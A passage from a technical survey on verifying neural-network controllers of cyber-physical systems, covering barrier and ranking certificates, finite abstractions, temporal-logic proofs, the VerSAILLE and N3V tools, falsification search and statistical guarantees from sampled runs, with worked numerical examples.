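Li and colleagues therefore check that every state x in the box either has V(x) ≥ ρ, or has a successor x' that is in the box and satisfies V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). If a state in the box has V below ρ, its successor is then also in the box with V below ρ. So the part of the box where V < ρ is invariant, and every trajectory that starts there converges to the rest point. In the rotating example, this region is the disc when ρ = 1.

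A verifier may be unable to check a correct certificate, such as B(x) = x² − 2x. To confirm the barrier's third condition on a small interval, the verifier must show either that B(x) is positive throughout the interval or that B(x') is at most 0 throughout it. Neither is true on an interval around x = 0, because B(x) is negative just above 0 and B(x') is positive just below 0. The piece containing 0 therefore remains undecided however finely the verifier splits the intervals.

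Subtracting 0.5 from B solves the problem. The function x² − 2x − 0.5 still meets the first two conditions, and it is at most 0 between about −0.22 and 2.22. From any state in that interval, the next state lies between about −0.11 and 1.11, well inside the interval, so the check succeeds on every piece if the split is fine enough.

The same difficulty occurs at a rest point, where V and its successor value are both 0. A sample script in the tutorial by Li and colleagues allows a tolerance of 0.000001, with κ = 0.1. Applying that inequality repeatedly shows only that V eventually falls to about 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, provided the state stays in the box. For continuous time, the tutorial excludes a small region around the rest point and proves that trajectories enter it. Both methods prove that the state gets close to the rest point, which is usually enough in practice.

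Certificates from CEGIS often satisfy the required conditions by only a small margin, because training stops once the samples satisfy them. Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the loss. The program divides the region into boxes, computes a guaranteed lower bound for the required inequality on each, and adjusts the network by gradient descent wherever that bound is negative. If a box's bound stays at or below zero, the program splits the box. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS. That is the tutorial's only performance figure. It supports the case for certified training, but it doesn't measure the size of the region the certificate covers or compare the tool with an SMT solver.

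### Whether a certificate needs a model

A certificate can be learned without an explicit model of the system, because learning requires only pairs of a state and its successor, which a simulator or the physical robot can supply. Proving the certificate does require a model, because the barrier's third condition concerns the successor of every state with B ≤ 0, including states that nobody has sampled. Manganaris and colleagues list "not requiring an explicit system model" among the advantages of certificate methods, but this is true only of learning the certificate.

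For any finite list of samples from the small loop, we can change the environment model at one unsampled state in I, say 1.2345, so that that state's successor is −1. The samples still fit, so the learner produces the same B, but the claim is now false. To rule this out, the verifier needs the equations of f or at least a limit on how sharply f can change between samples, which is also knowledge about the model.

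Both papers confirm this. Abate writes that the SMT queries use "the full knowledge of the models". Manganaris and colleagues warn that a learned certificate may violate its conditions between samples, and name SMT checking as a remedy. Abate also describes a variant that uses samples alone instead of a solver, but its guarantee is only statistical. The model can itself be a network trained on data, which α,β-CROWN accepts, but the proof is then valid only for that learned model.

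### Random environments

Suppose a fault sometimes disturbs the small loop. At each step the state doubles with probability 1/4 and halves otherwise, and states of 16 or more are bad. Three faults in a row lead from 2 to 16, so no barrier function can exist. One can still bound the probability of a failure, with a function M that satisfies:

- M(x) ≥ 0 everywhere, and M(x) ≥ 1 on the bad set;
- M(x) ≤ p on I;
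- the expected value of M(x') is at most M(x) at every state outside the bad set.

The probability of ever entering the bad set is then at most p. If we freeze each trajectory when it enters the bad set, the average of M over all trajectories never rises, so it is always at most p. M is at least 1 on every frozen trajectory and at least 0 on the others, so at most a fraction p of the trajectories can be frozen.

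With M(x) = x/16, the expected next value of M is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.875 times the current one. M is at most 2/16 on I, so the probability of failure is at most 12.5%. A better choice is M(x) = (x/16)^(log₂ 3). Halving x then divides M by 3 and doubling x multiplies it by 3, so the expected value stays the same (0.75/3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1). This M is at most 1/27 on I, so the bound falls to 3.7%, which is the exact probability of failure from x = 2. A weak bound may therefore be due to a poor certificate rather than a dangerous controller.

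The loop reaches a target with probability 1 if V is never negative and its expected value falls by at least ε at every step outside the target. The average number of steps is then at most V(x₀)/ε. For the target x ≤ 1, let V(x) be 1 + log₂ x above 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. Outside the target, V falls by 1 with probability 3/4 and rises by 1 with probability 1/4, so it falls by 0.5 on average. V is at most 2 on I, so the loop takes at most 4 steps on average to reach the target. The original claim about *every* trajectory is still false, because the loop would never reach the target during an endless series of faults, although such a series has probability zero.

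A supermartingale is a process whose expected value never rises. Abate lists supermartingale rules for safety, reaching, reach-avoid and omega-regular specifications. The same learner and verifier can search for supermartingale functions, but the verifier must also bound an average over the noise at every state, in addition to bounding the network itself.

### VerSAILLE: proving the physics separately

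Checking a learned certificate involves the network and the physics together. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, separates them. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits several actions in each state, and a proof that the system is safe whichever permitted action the controller takes. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations, and checked by the proof assistant KeYmaera X. It then remains to show that the network always outputs a permitted action.

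In their cruise control example, the front car drives at constant speed, p is the gap, c is the speed at which the gap closes, and B is now the strongest braking. The invariant requires the braking distance c²/(2B) to fit into the gap. The controller may always brake fully. It may take any other action only if the braking distance will still fit at the next decision, at most 0.1 seconds later, and the gap stays positive in between.

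With B = 100, a gap of 50 and a closing speed of 90, the braking distance is 40.5. If the car coasts for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 41 and the braking distance stays at 40.5, so coasting is permitted. If the car accelerates at 100 instead, the gap shrinks to 40.5 and the braking distance grows to 50, so the envelope forbids it.

A program called ModelPlex derives a formula for the permitted actions from the envelope. The network's output must satisfy this formula for every state in the invariant. If it does, the first action is permitted, the proof about the physics shows that the next state is also in the invariant, and the same argument applies at every later step. This is an open-loop condition that involves no trajectory or differential equation. VerSAILLE provides the translation that Tran and Xiang called a largely open problem, for systems where someone has already proved an envelope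 safe. After retraining the network, engineers need to repeat only the check on the network.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a network may take a forbidden action and still avoid a crash. It also contains squares and products, which ordinary network verifiers do not accept. The group's tool, N3V, replaces the nonlinear constraints with linear approximations and passes the resulting problems to an existing verifier. When that verifier reports a violation, N3V finds the surrounding region on which the ReLU network is linear and does an exact check of the original constraints there. This check involves only as many variables as the network has inputs, so it is feasible for controllers with few inputs. The check also makes the method complete for ReLU networks and polynomial constraints.

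#### Cruise control and the comparison with closed-loop tools

The general-purpose solvers had failed on the network with four layers of 64 neurons. N3V analyzed it in 87 seconds and found that about 3% of the inputs led to unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the regions that N3V had found. They did this twice, in effect repeating a learner-verifier cycle in which the learner trains the controller instead of the certificate. N3V then proved in 124 seconds that the resulting network was safe for an unlimited time, except at gaps below 0.08 with low relative speeds, where the car would need a backup brake.

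They also tried four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the state space. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control period. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned "unknown" in every configuration tested. The paper's comparison lists N3V at 100% of the state space, which leaves out the small exception.

These figures show how much a known invariant helps, but they do not rank the tools. N3V started from a proof about the physics, while the other tools had to analyse the physics themselves. The group tried to give NNV the same advantage by asking it to show that no trajectory leaves the invariant, but the invariant's boundary is curved and NNV accepts only linear constraints. With one coarse approximation, NNV "verified" part of the original, unsafe network. The closed-loop tools date from the 2022 competition, so their successors might do better.

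#### Aircraft collision avoidance

The largest test used networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. An earlier proof in differential dynamic logic supplied the envelope. The system has a separate network for each previous advisory, and N3V checked eight of these networks for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. The check covered height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet.

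| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
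| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

In one counterexample, the network outputs a climb advisory and then a descend advisory, and six seconds later the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The exact checks mattered for the "do not climb" network, because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms.

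The two positive results do not show that the whole system is safe, because either network may issue an advisory that switches the system to one of the six unsafe networks for the next decision. The analysis also leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict". N3V found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well when the other aircraft is climbing or descending. The test is therefore more convincing as a search for faults than as a safety proof. It lists every region of the tested inputs where a network breaks the envelope's rules, which no number of simulations could do.

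#### An airship in random wind

Teuber and colleagues also trained a controller to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, yet N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures require particular sequences of gusts that almost never occur in uniformly random wind. The controller fails the check because it must be safe under every possible sequence to satisfy the envelope. If the wind really were uniformly random, a supermartingale might show that the same controller crashes very rarely, without contradicting N3V's result, because it would take into account how likely the gusts are.

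## Proofs of general temporal formulas

Reachable sets and the certificates described so far mostly prove that a closed loop avoids a bad set, reaches a target or settles somewhere. Temporal formulas can require more than this. For example, "answer every request" relates two moments on the same trajectory, and a patrol must continue forever. To prove such a formula, a verifier can reduce the continuous system to a finite graph, combine a certificate with an automaton that tracks the formula, or compute the formula's robustness value as a function of the initial state.

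### Finite abstractions

A finite abstraction is a graph whose nodes are cells of the state space. The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells, so that each atomic proposition has the same truth value throughout a cell.
2. Draw an edge from one cell to another unless a one-step reachable set shows that no state in the first has its next state in the second.
3. Translate "not φ" into a Büchi automaton, which accepts a sequence if it can visit one of its accepting states infinitely often while reading it.
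4. Pair every cell with every automaton state, and search this product graph for a path from an initial node to a cycle through an accepting state.

If the search finds no violating path, φ holds on every trajectory. Step 2 kept every transition that can occur, so the cells a trajectory visits at each step form a path in the graph, with the same labels as the trajectory. A trajectory that violated φ would therefore produce a violating path. The graph is said to simulate the continuous system.

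The converse fails, because the graph can contain a path that violates the formula even when every trajectory satisfies it. The small loop, which halves the state at every step, satisfies "whenever x ≥ 1, x is later below 0.5". With the cells A = [0, 0.5), B = [0.5, 1) and C = [1, 2], the edges are C → B, B → A and A → A, plus C → C because the state 2 moves to 1. The graph therefore contains a path that stays in C forever and violates the formula. No trajectory follows this path, because only the state 2 stays in C for a step, and it moves to 1, which then moves to 0.5 in B. The path is spurious because it joins a step that ends at one state in a cell to a step that starts at a different state in the same cell.

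Splitting C at 1.5 removes the problem. The upper half leads to the lower half or to B, the lower half leads only to B, and the only remaining cycle is A → A. The formula then holds without a time limit. In general, the verifier can use a violating path only to choose which cells to split or which trajectories to simulate.

The cells must also cover every state the loop can enter. If a trajectory can leave the grid, the graph needs an extra cell for everything outside, because otherwise a cell with no outgoing edge would look safe.

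#### A robot with a laser scanner

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) applies this approach to a robot that moves among polygonal obstacles. A LiDAR scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in N fixed directions, and a ReLU network turns the measurements into an action. The robot's dynamics are linear and discrete-time. The aim is to find starting states from which the robot never hits an obstacle.

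The scanner makes it difficult to choose cells because the formula for a measured distance depends on which obstacle edge the laser hits. If a laser points east and hits a wall at position 10, the measured distance is 10 minus the robot's east-west coordinate. If the robot moves north past the end of the wall, the laser hits something else and the formula changes. The algorithm therefore traces a line backward from each obstacle corner along each laser direction. These lines cut the workspace into regions. Each laser hits a single edge throughout each region, so the whole scan is a linear function of position plus a constant. The algorithm uses a grid to divide the other state variables, such as velocity.

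The algorithm starts with an edge between every two cells and deletes those it can prove impossible. For each pair of cells, a Boolean solver proposes an assignment of active and inactive ReLUs, and a convex solver checks whether the assignment is consistent with the weights, the scan and the dynamics. If it isn't, the convex solver returns a small set of conflicting constraints, which rules out many other assignments. The algorithm then marks every cell that touches an obstacle as unsafe, then every cell with an edge to an unsafe cell, and repeats until nothing changes. Every trajectory from the remaining cells is safe at all time steps, though a robot could still pass through a thin wall between two steps.

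The division is fast, producing 142,487 regions in 87 seconds for 12 obstacle corners and 298 lasers. Analysing the network takes longer, so Sun and colleagues first collect the impossible ReLU patterns for each region. In one region, a network of 32 neurons had only 11 possible patterns out of 4.3 billion. The time this preprocessing takes depends more on the network's depth than on its size. For 102 neurons, it took 43 seconds with one hidden layer and 293 with two, and for 62 neurons in three layers it took three and a half hours. With the stored patterns, a transition check on a two-layer network of 182 neurons took 194 seconds. Without them, even a two-layer network of 42 neurons timed out after an hour.

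The paper reports times for separate stages but not for a complete run, perhaps because there are so many pairs of cells to check. Checking a two-layer network of 82 neurons took 2.6 seconds, apparently for one pair. The smallest workspace in the paper has 111 regions and so about 12,000 pairs, which would take nine hours to check, and dividing the velocities into a grid would add more pairs. At the same rate, 142,487 regions would take about 1,700 years. The algorithm avoids many checks by testing groups of regions together, but the paper doesn't report how many it avoids. The paper checks only obstacle avoidance, although the same graph could be combined with an automaton to check a richer formula.

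#### Why fast controllers are harder to verify

A controller that reacts more often usually performs better, but it can make a finite abstraction useless, because each step in the abstraction's graph discards the state's position within its cell. Suppose the cells have width 1 and the state drifts right by 0.1 per second. With one decision per second, the cell [3, 4] leads to [3.1, 4.1], which overlaps the next cell, so a path in the graph can move one cell per second, ten times the true speed. With 100 decisions per second, the cell leads to [3.001, 4.001], which still overlaps the next cell, so a path can move 100 cells per second.

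ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured how control frequency affects the verification of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They divided the two state variables, distance from the centre line and heading error, into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells. Using a graph of the cells, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from 90% of them at 1 Hz, 89% at 2 Hz and 76% at 10 Hz, but could not prove it for any cell at 100 Hz.

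Their own method assumes that the controller reacts continuously. It replaces the network in and around each cell with a linear function plus an error interval. The reachability tool CORA can compute the sets of states the aircraft can reach over a whole time step with this simpler controller acting continuously, so the graph loses information about the position only once per time step. To decide where the linear function has to be valid, the method simulates random trajectories from the cell and draws an enlarged box around their start and end points. It checks that CORA's sets stay inside the box at every moment, and if they don't, it enlarges the box and tries again.

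This method classed 84% of the cells as safe, but that figure depends on the error intervals, which the method takes from observed differences between the network and the linear function. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used two network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to try to prove the intervals. For about 80% of the cells, the verifiers neither proved nor refuted the intervals, even when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours. In a few other cells, the true error exceeded the interval by about 5%. Enlarging the intervals by 10% lowered the safe share only to 83%, but most of the checks still failed. The result is promising for the method but is not yet a proof about this controller.

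The graph can also be used to check a second property, persistence, which requires the aircraft to end up near the centre line and stay there. Starting from the initial cells, the algorithm follows the edges until the set of occupied cells stops changing. At 1 Hz, the set stopped changing after 20 simulated seconds and covered only a small area around the centre, so the aircraft is guaranteed to stay in that area indefinitely from then on.

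### Certificates combined with an automaton

A certificate can replace the graph search without dividing the state space. The combined system has states (x, q), where q is the state of the Büchi automaton for "not φ". If every run of this system visits accepting states only finitely often, the automaton accepts no trajectory, so φ holds.

A ranking function can prove that a loop visits some set only finitely often. It is a function V that is never negative, never rises along a trajectory, and falls by at least a fixed amount ξ at every visit to the set. For the small loop, V(x) = x shows that x > 0.1 happens only finitely often, because V falls by x/2, and so by more than 0.05, at each such state. V is at most 2 on I, so there are fewer than 40 visits. (There are really at most five.)

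#### Closure certificates

Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Closure Certificates*, use a function T of two states instead. T(x, y) must be at least 0 whenever the loop can get from x to y in one or more steps. For a set that the loop should visit only finitely often, a bounded function T must satisfy three conditions, where x' is again the next state after x:

- T(x, x') ≥ 0 for every x;
- if T(x', y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0;
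- if x₀ is an initial state, y and z are in the set, T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then T(x₀, z) ≤ T(x₀, y) − ξ.

The first condition covers one step, and the second extends it backward to any number of steps, so T(x₀, ·) is never negative along a trajectory from x₀. By the third condition, it falls by at least ξ from each visit to the next. Since T is bounded, there can be only finitely many visits.

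For the small loop on [0, 2], let T(x, y) be y if y ≤ x/2, and −1 otherwise. The next state x' is x/2, so T(x, x') = x/2 and the first condition holds. The second holds because y ≤ x/4 implies y ≤ x/2. The third holds because z is at most y/2, so T falls by at least y/2, which is more than 0.05 when y > 0.1.

Using pairs makes it possible to divide the set into parts and give each part its own ranking argument. This would be unsound with single steps. Suppose a loop alternates between a and b. The step from a to b cannot follow itself, and neither can the step from b to a, so each kind of step comes to an end on its own, but together they continue forever. A function of pairs avoids this mistake because a also reaches itself in two steps, and no valid ranking argument allows a state to rank below itself.

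Using pairs of states can also allow simpler formulas. In one example, every state moves to 0, the initial states are 1, 3, 5, …, and the bad states are 2, 4, 6, …. A polynomial barrier function must change sign between each initial state and the next bad one, so its degree grows with the length of the list. With pairs, T(x, y) = −y is enough however long the list is, because it is at least 0 only when y ≤ 0, and every bad state is positive.

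This approach requires a larger search. Murali and colleagues look for polynomial certificates using sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For six state variables and polynomials of degree four, the solver works with a matrix of 28 rows for a function of one state, 91 for a function of two, and 190 for the third condition, which compares three states. A formula also needs a separate polynomial for every pair of automaton states, and the number of automaton states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

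Earlier work used only barrier functions, which had to show that the automaton never enters an accepting state. This fails for "eventually x stays at or below 0.1" in the small loop, because the first few states are above 0.1 and the automaton for the negation may visit accepting states for a while. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, calls the use of state-based certificates beyond safety inherently conservative, which is right about barrier functions alone but too strong for ranking functions. If a deterministic loop visits a set only finitely often, V(x) can be the number of remaining visits starting from x, so a ranking function that depends only on the current state always exists, though it may be too complicated to find.

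#### Checking a given network or designing a new controller

Sum-of-squares programming needs polynomial dynamics, and a loop containing a ReLU network is not polynomial. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) address neural controllers directly in *Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*, an ICLR workshop paper. They use a closure certificate to prove that a loop with a trained network satisfies an omega-regular property, or satisfies it with probability 1 when the environment is noisy. They tested a prototype on several common benchmarks.

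*Neural Closure Certificates* (Nadali, Murali and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network as the certificate itself, trained on data from a system whose equations are unknown. As with barrier functions learned from samples, a proof needs a further assumption about the dynamics.

*Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) designs a controller instead of verifying a given one. Verifying a given network π requires the certificate's conditions to hold for the next state f(x, π(x)), whereas design requires only that *some* action u lead to a next state f(x, u) that meets them. The search therefore finds a certificate and a controller together. As with FOSSIL, the proof covers only the new controller.

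Designing a controller also changes which automaton can be used. A verifier can use a nondeterministic automaton, because it has to exclude every possible choice of transitions anyway. A controller that uses the automaton's state as its memory needs that state to be unique at each step, so the automaton must be deterministic. Murali and colleagues use a parity automaton, which gives each state a number and accepts if the lowest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The certificate must then show that the loop visits some sets infinitely often and others only finitely often. Their case studies again use sum-of-squares programming.

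#### Formulas that hold with a certain probability

In a random environment, even a good controller may violate φ, so it is useful to prove a lower bound on the probability that φ holds. For the faulty version of the small loop, which doubles the state with probability 1/4 and otherwise halves it, this proof needs two arguments. Let φ be "x always stays below 16, and x ≤ 1 happens again and again". The supermartingale in the previous section shows that the loop, starting in I, reaches 16 with probability at most 1/27. The ranking argument in that section shows that the loop returns to x ≤ 1 with probability 1 every time it leaves. Together, they prove that φ holds with probability at least 26/27, or about 96.3%.

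In *Supermartingale certificates for quantitative omega-regular verification and control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first supermartingale certificate that gives such bounds for general omega-regular properties. They define it on the product of the random system and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may make nondeterministic choices at first but is deterministic once it enters the part that contains its accepting states. The method covers both verification and controller design.

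#### Do certificates serve only invariance and stability?

The certificates above cover every omega-regular property, and so all of LTL, without a time limit. Finite abstractions cover the same class. The survey by Manganaris and colleagues ranks finite abstractions at the highest level and certificate functions at the lowest, as a method for invariance and stability. This ranking is wrong if it is meant to describe what certificates can prove.

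The survey's claim is more accurate as a description of practice. Most of the work on omega-regular certificates either designs a new controller or assumes polynomial dynamics, and the paper by Wang and colleagues is a workshop paper with a prototype, so there is little evidence that the method works for a large trained network. The survey's classification is also partly justified, because a closure certificate proves something close to stability, namely that the combined system eventually leaves certain states for good. The automaton makes this simple property equivalent to a complicated formula about the original loop, but it also enlarges the state space.

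### A formula as part of the network

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, start from the observation that the robustness value of an STL formula involves only minimums and maximums, and ReLU units can compute both exactly:

min(a, b) = ½ [ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)].

For a = 1.5 and b = 1, this gives ½ (2.5 − 0 − 0.5 − 0) = 1. Their program, STL2NN, translates any STL formula with a finite horizon and linear inequalities into a ReLU network in this way. The formula determines all the weights, so the network needs no training. To find the minimum of many values, the network compares them in pairs, keeps the smaller value from each pair, and repeats until one remains, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

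A second network computes the trajectory. It contains one copy of the controller and the environment model for each step, and it passes all earlier states along unchanged. Joining the two networks gives a function R that takes the initial state x₀ and returns the robustness value of the trajectory that starts there. If an ordinary open-loop verifier shows that R is positive on all of I, the controller satisfies φ from every state in I.

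For three steps of the small loop and "always x ≥ −0.5", R(x₀) is the smallest of x₀ + 0.5, x₀/2 + 0.5, x₀/4 + 0.5 and x₀/8 + 0.5. For positive x₀ the last is the smallest, so R(x₀) = x₀/8 + 0.5, and its minimum on [1, 2] is 0.625.

This solves the problem with using reachable sets to check "answer every request". All the states in the formula are functions of the same x₀, so the verifier can track which later state follows from which earlier one.

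The environment model also has to be a network, so Hashemi and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 1 to 1.5 million transitions from the known equations. They computed the range of R with star sets, either exactly or with a faster approximation. The table shows the lower end of that range, and a positive value proves the claim.

| System | Steps | Exact: lowest R | Time | Approximate: lowest R | Time |
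|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables, reach-avoid | 100 | 0.0150 | 1,167 s | −0.0319 | 35 s |
| Three state variables, reach-avoid | 50 | 0.0058 | 1,903 s | −0.0308 | 43 s |
| Cruise control, trained model | 53 | 15.9 | 260 s | 11.7 | 24 s |
| Cruise control, linear model without drag | 53 | 17.1 | 139 s | 17.1 | 5.5 s |

The approximation is sufficient when the margin is wide, but the narrow margins in the first two rows need the exact method. These proofs are about the trained models. The paper gives no bound on how far those models are from the original equations, and a small modelling error could eliminate a margin of 0.0058.

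The cruise control formula is a response property requiring that, whenever the gap is below the safe distance, it exceed a slightly larger distance within 0.3 seconds. The lowest robustness is 15.9, so the gap cannot have been below the safe distance, because it would have had to grow by more than 15 units in 0.3 seconds. The experiment therefore does not test whether the car recovers from following too closely.

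Artificial examples provide a more convincing test of longer formulas. In one, a point in the plane must visit several regions in order, each within its own time window. With a controller of only eight hidden neurons, the exact method took 78 seconds for two regions, 1,955 for three and 2,369 for four. With the last window one step later, the method showed within 1,023 seconds that the formula fails for some initial states. In another test, a controller with three hidden layers of 30 neurons had to bring a linear system into smaller and smaller regions over 60 steps. Hashemi and colleagues divided the initial set into 25 squares. Each square took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes, and all 25 took 4.3 hours.

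### A limit on how fast the robustness can change

Exact star sets work only for ReLU networks. For controllers with tanh units, Hashemi and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the initial state by a distance r changes R by at most L·r. Evaluating R at one initial state therefore also bounds R at nearby initial states.

In the small loop, R(x₀) = x₀/8 + 0.5, so L = 1/8. At the sample x₀ = 1.5, the robustness is 0.6875. Every state in I is within 0.5 of this sample, so R is at least 0.6875 − 0.5/8 = 0.625 on all of I. One simulation is therefore enough to prove the claim for three steps. Even the much looser constant L = 1 would give a positive bound, 0.1875.

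The algorithm, Lip-Verify, evaluates R at the corners of a box instead of the centre. It accepts the box if the diagonal is shorter than the lowest corner value divided by L. If a corner value is negative, the algorithm has found a counterexample. If neither condition holds, it splits the box and tests the pieces. The same argument would allow boxes twice as wide, because every point of a box is within half a diagonal of some corner.

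The proof is valid only if L is at least as large as the function's steepest slope. Lip-Verify first bounds the input of every neuron, which limits how steep each tanh or ReLU can be. It then writes these limits as quadratic inequalities and uses a semidefinite program to find an L that follows from all of them together. L is therefore a proved upper bound, subject to the earlier caveat about floating-point solvers. Although the paper uses the word "sampling" to describe the method, it does not estimate L from the steepest slope between sampled pairs of initial states. Such an estimate could be too small, because the function may be steeper elsewhere, and the proof would then be invalid.

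Hashemi and colleagues call the method sound and complete. The one exception to completeness is when the lowest robustness on I is exactly zero, because the algorithm may then keep splitting forever.

The proofs require a lot of computation even for small systems. Verifying a model with two state variables and five hidden neurons in the controller took 90 seconds and three rounds of splitting. A linear system that changes over time, run for 50 steps, required cutting the initial set into 64 pieces, which took about six minutes each. A quadrotor with six state variables had to reach one of two regions within 20 steps, or one second of flight, and avoid a third. Its initial positions formed a cube about 0.04 wide, and its initial velocities were exactly zero. The initial set was cut into 64 pieces, which took an average of 125 minutes each, or 133 hours in total.

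The quadrotor's environment model was again a trained network. For models given as general nonlinear differential equations, the computed constants were so large that Lip-Verify's results were inconclusive.

### Composing verified controllers

Long tasks often consist of short ones, each of which may have its own network. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic* (2022) combines automata with reachability tools to check whether a system can complete an LTL task by switching between given trained controllers. The automaton determines which regions the system may visit next, and a reachability tool checks whether one of the controllers gets it there. The paper demonstrates the method on navigation tasks for aerial vehicles. The method also works with controllers that are not networks if a suitable reachability tool exists.

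Combining finite proofs can give a guarantee without a time limit. Suppose a robot must keep returning to two offices. One proof shows that controller 1 brings it from every state in a set S₁, which lies inside the first office, to a set S₂ inside the second office within 50 steps. Another shows that controller 2 brings it from every state in S₂ back to S₁ within 60 steps. If the robot starts in S₁ and switches controllers each time it reaches the next set, it will visit both offices infinitely often.

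This works only if each controller provably ends inside the set from which the next one was verified. If controller 2 can only be shown to reach a set slightly larger than S₁, the first proof does not cover the next round, and someone has to enlarge S₁ and verify controller 1 again. The proof also applies only when the networks take turns in the verified order, so a single network trained on the whole patrol would need its own proof.

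## Evidence from sampled trajectories and run-time monitors

Nearly all the proofs so far needed the network's weights, the equations of the environment model, or both. Engineers often have neither, because the controller may be a supplier's program and the environment may be a large simulator or a physical robot. Even when engineers have full access, industrial systems are often too large and complex to verify exhaustively, as Waga (2020) points out in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*. Engineers can still run the loop, compute the robustness value ρ of each trajectory, and work out what the results imply about initial states they haven't tried.

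### Searching for a violation

The robustness value turns falsification into a minimisation problem. The search varies x₀ over I to make ρ as small as possible, and stops as soon as ρ is negative. If the loop also has outside inputs, such as a driver's pedal movements, the search varies those too.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car that starts at rest and must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. A candidate input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards gives a robustness value of ρ = 0.42, a near miss. Full throttle throughout gives ρ = −0.21, which refutes the claim that the car stays within the limit. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish the near miss from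 a run at walking pace, but the robustness value does, so a search can try to reduce it.

The robustness value ρ is built from minimums and maximums, and the simulator is usually a black box, so most tools search without gradients. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods that teams entered in the competition's falsification category. Simulated annealing makes random changes and mostly keeps those that lower ρ. ARIsTEO, a tool for simulators that take hours per run, fits a fast approximate model to a few runs and searches that model instead. If a violation in the model does not occur in the real simulator, ARIsTEO refits the model and searches again. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to train a network that chooses each input during the run, with a reward based on how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation.

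Two of the benchmarks have neural controllers, one of which levitates a magnet. Whenever the magnet is too far from its reference position, it must return within 2 seconds and then stay close for at least 1 second. For such controllers, a search can also use the network's internal activity. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, which alternates between lowering ρ around promising inputs and looking for inputs that raise coverage, a measure of how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised.

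Knowledge of the system helps a search greatly. ATheNA, another entrant, combines ρ with a second score that engineers write by hand after studying the model. For two of the car requirements, ρ has no weight, so the number of simulations ATheNA needs reflects the engineers' insight as much as the algorithm. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues get this knowledge from a large language model instead. Their program gives the language model the names of the signals, the earlier inputs and outputs, and the moment that determined ρ, and the language model proposes the next input. On average, the program needed fewer simulations than the existing tools on 14 of 21 specifications, and on six its first input was usually a counterexample. A language model can use general knowledge, such as that full throttle makes a car go fast, but the benchmarks have been public for years, so its training data may also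 have contained solutions.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that the starts it did not try are safe. Suppose the small loop has a fault: a state between 1.6 and 1.6001 jumps to −1, and every other state halves as before. The claim "always x ≥ −0.5" is now false. Outside this window, the robustness ρ over three steps is x₀/8 + 0.5, which falls steadily as x₀ decreases to 1. A search that follows ρ downhill therefore moves to x₀ = 1 and stops at ρ = 0.625. Random sampling does little better, since 1,000 uniformly random starts have about a 90% chance of all missing the window.

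### What a thousand clean runs establish

Random samples do support a weaker claim, provided they are independent. Suppose a start drawn from some distribution over I violates φ with probability p. If p is greater than ε, the probability that N independent starts all satisfy φ is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to a small number β gives

ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

For N = 1,000 and β = 0.001, ε is about 0.0069, so 1,000 runs without a violation give 99.9% confidence that p is below about 0.69%. Confidence here means that if p were higher, fewer than one in a thousand such experiments would produce no violation.

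This differs from the claim in the first section:

- **Universal claim:** no start in I violates φ.
- **Statistical claim:** with high confidence, a start drawn from the sampling distribution violates φ with at most a small probability.

In the faulty loop with uniformly distributed starts, p is 0.01%. The statistical claim is true and the universal claim is false.

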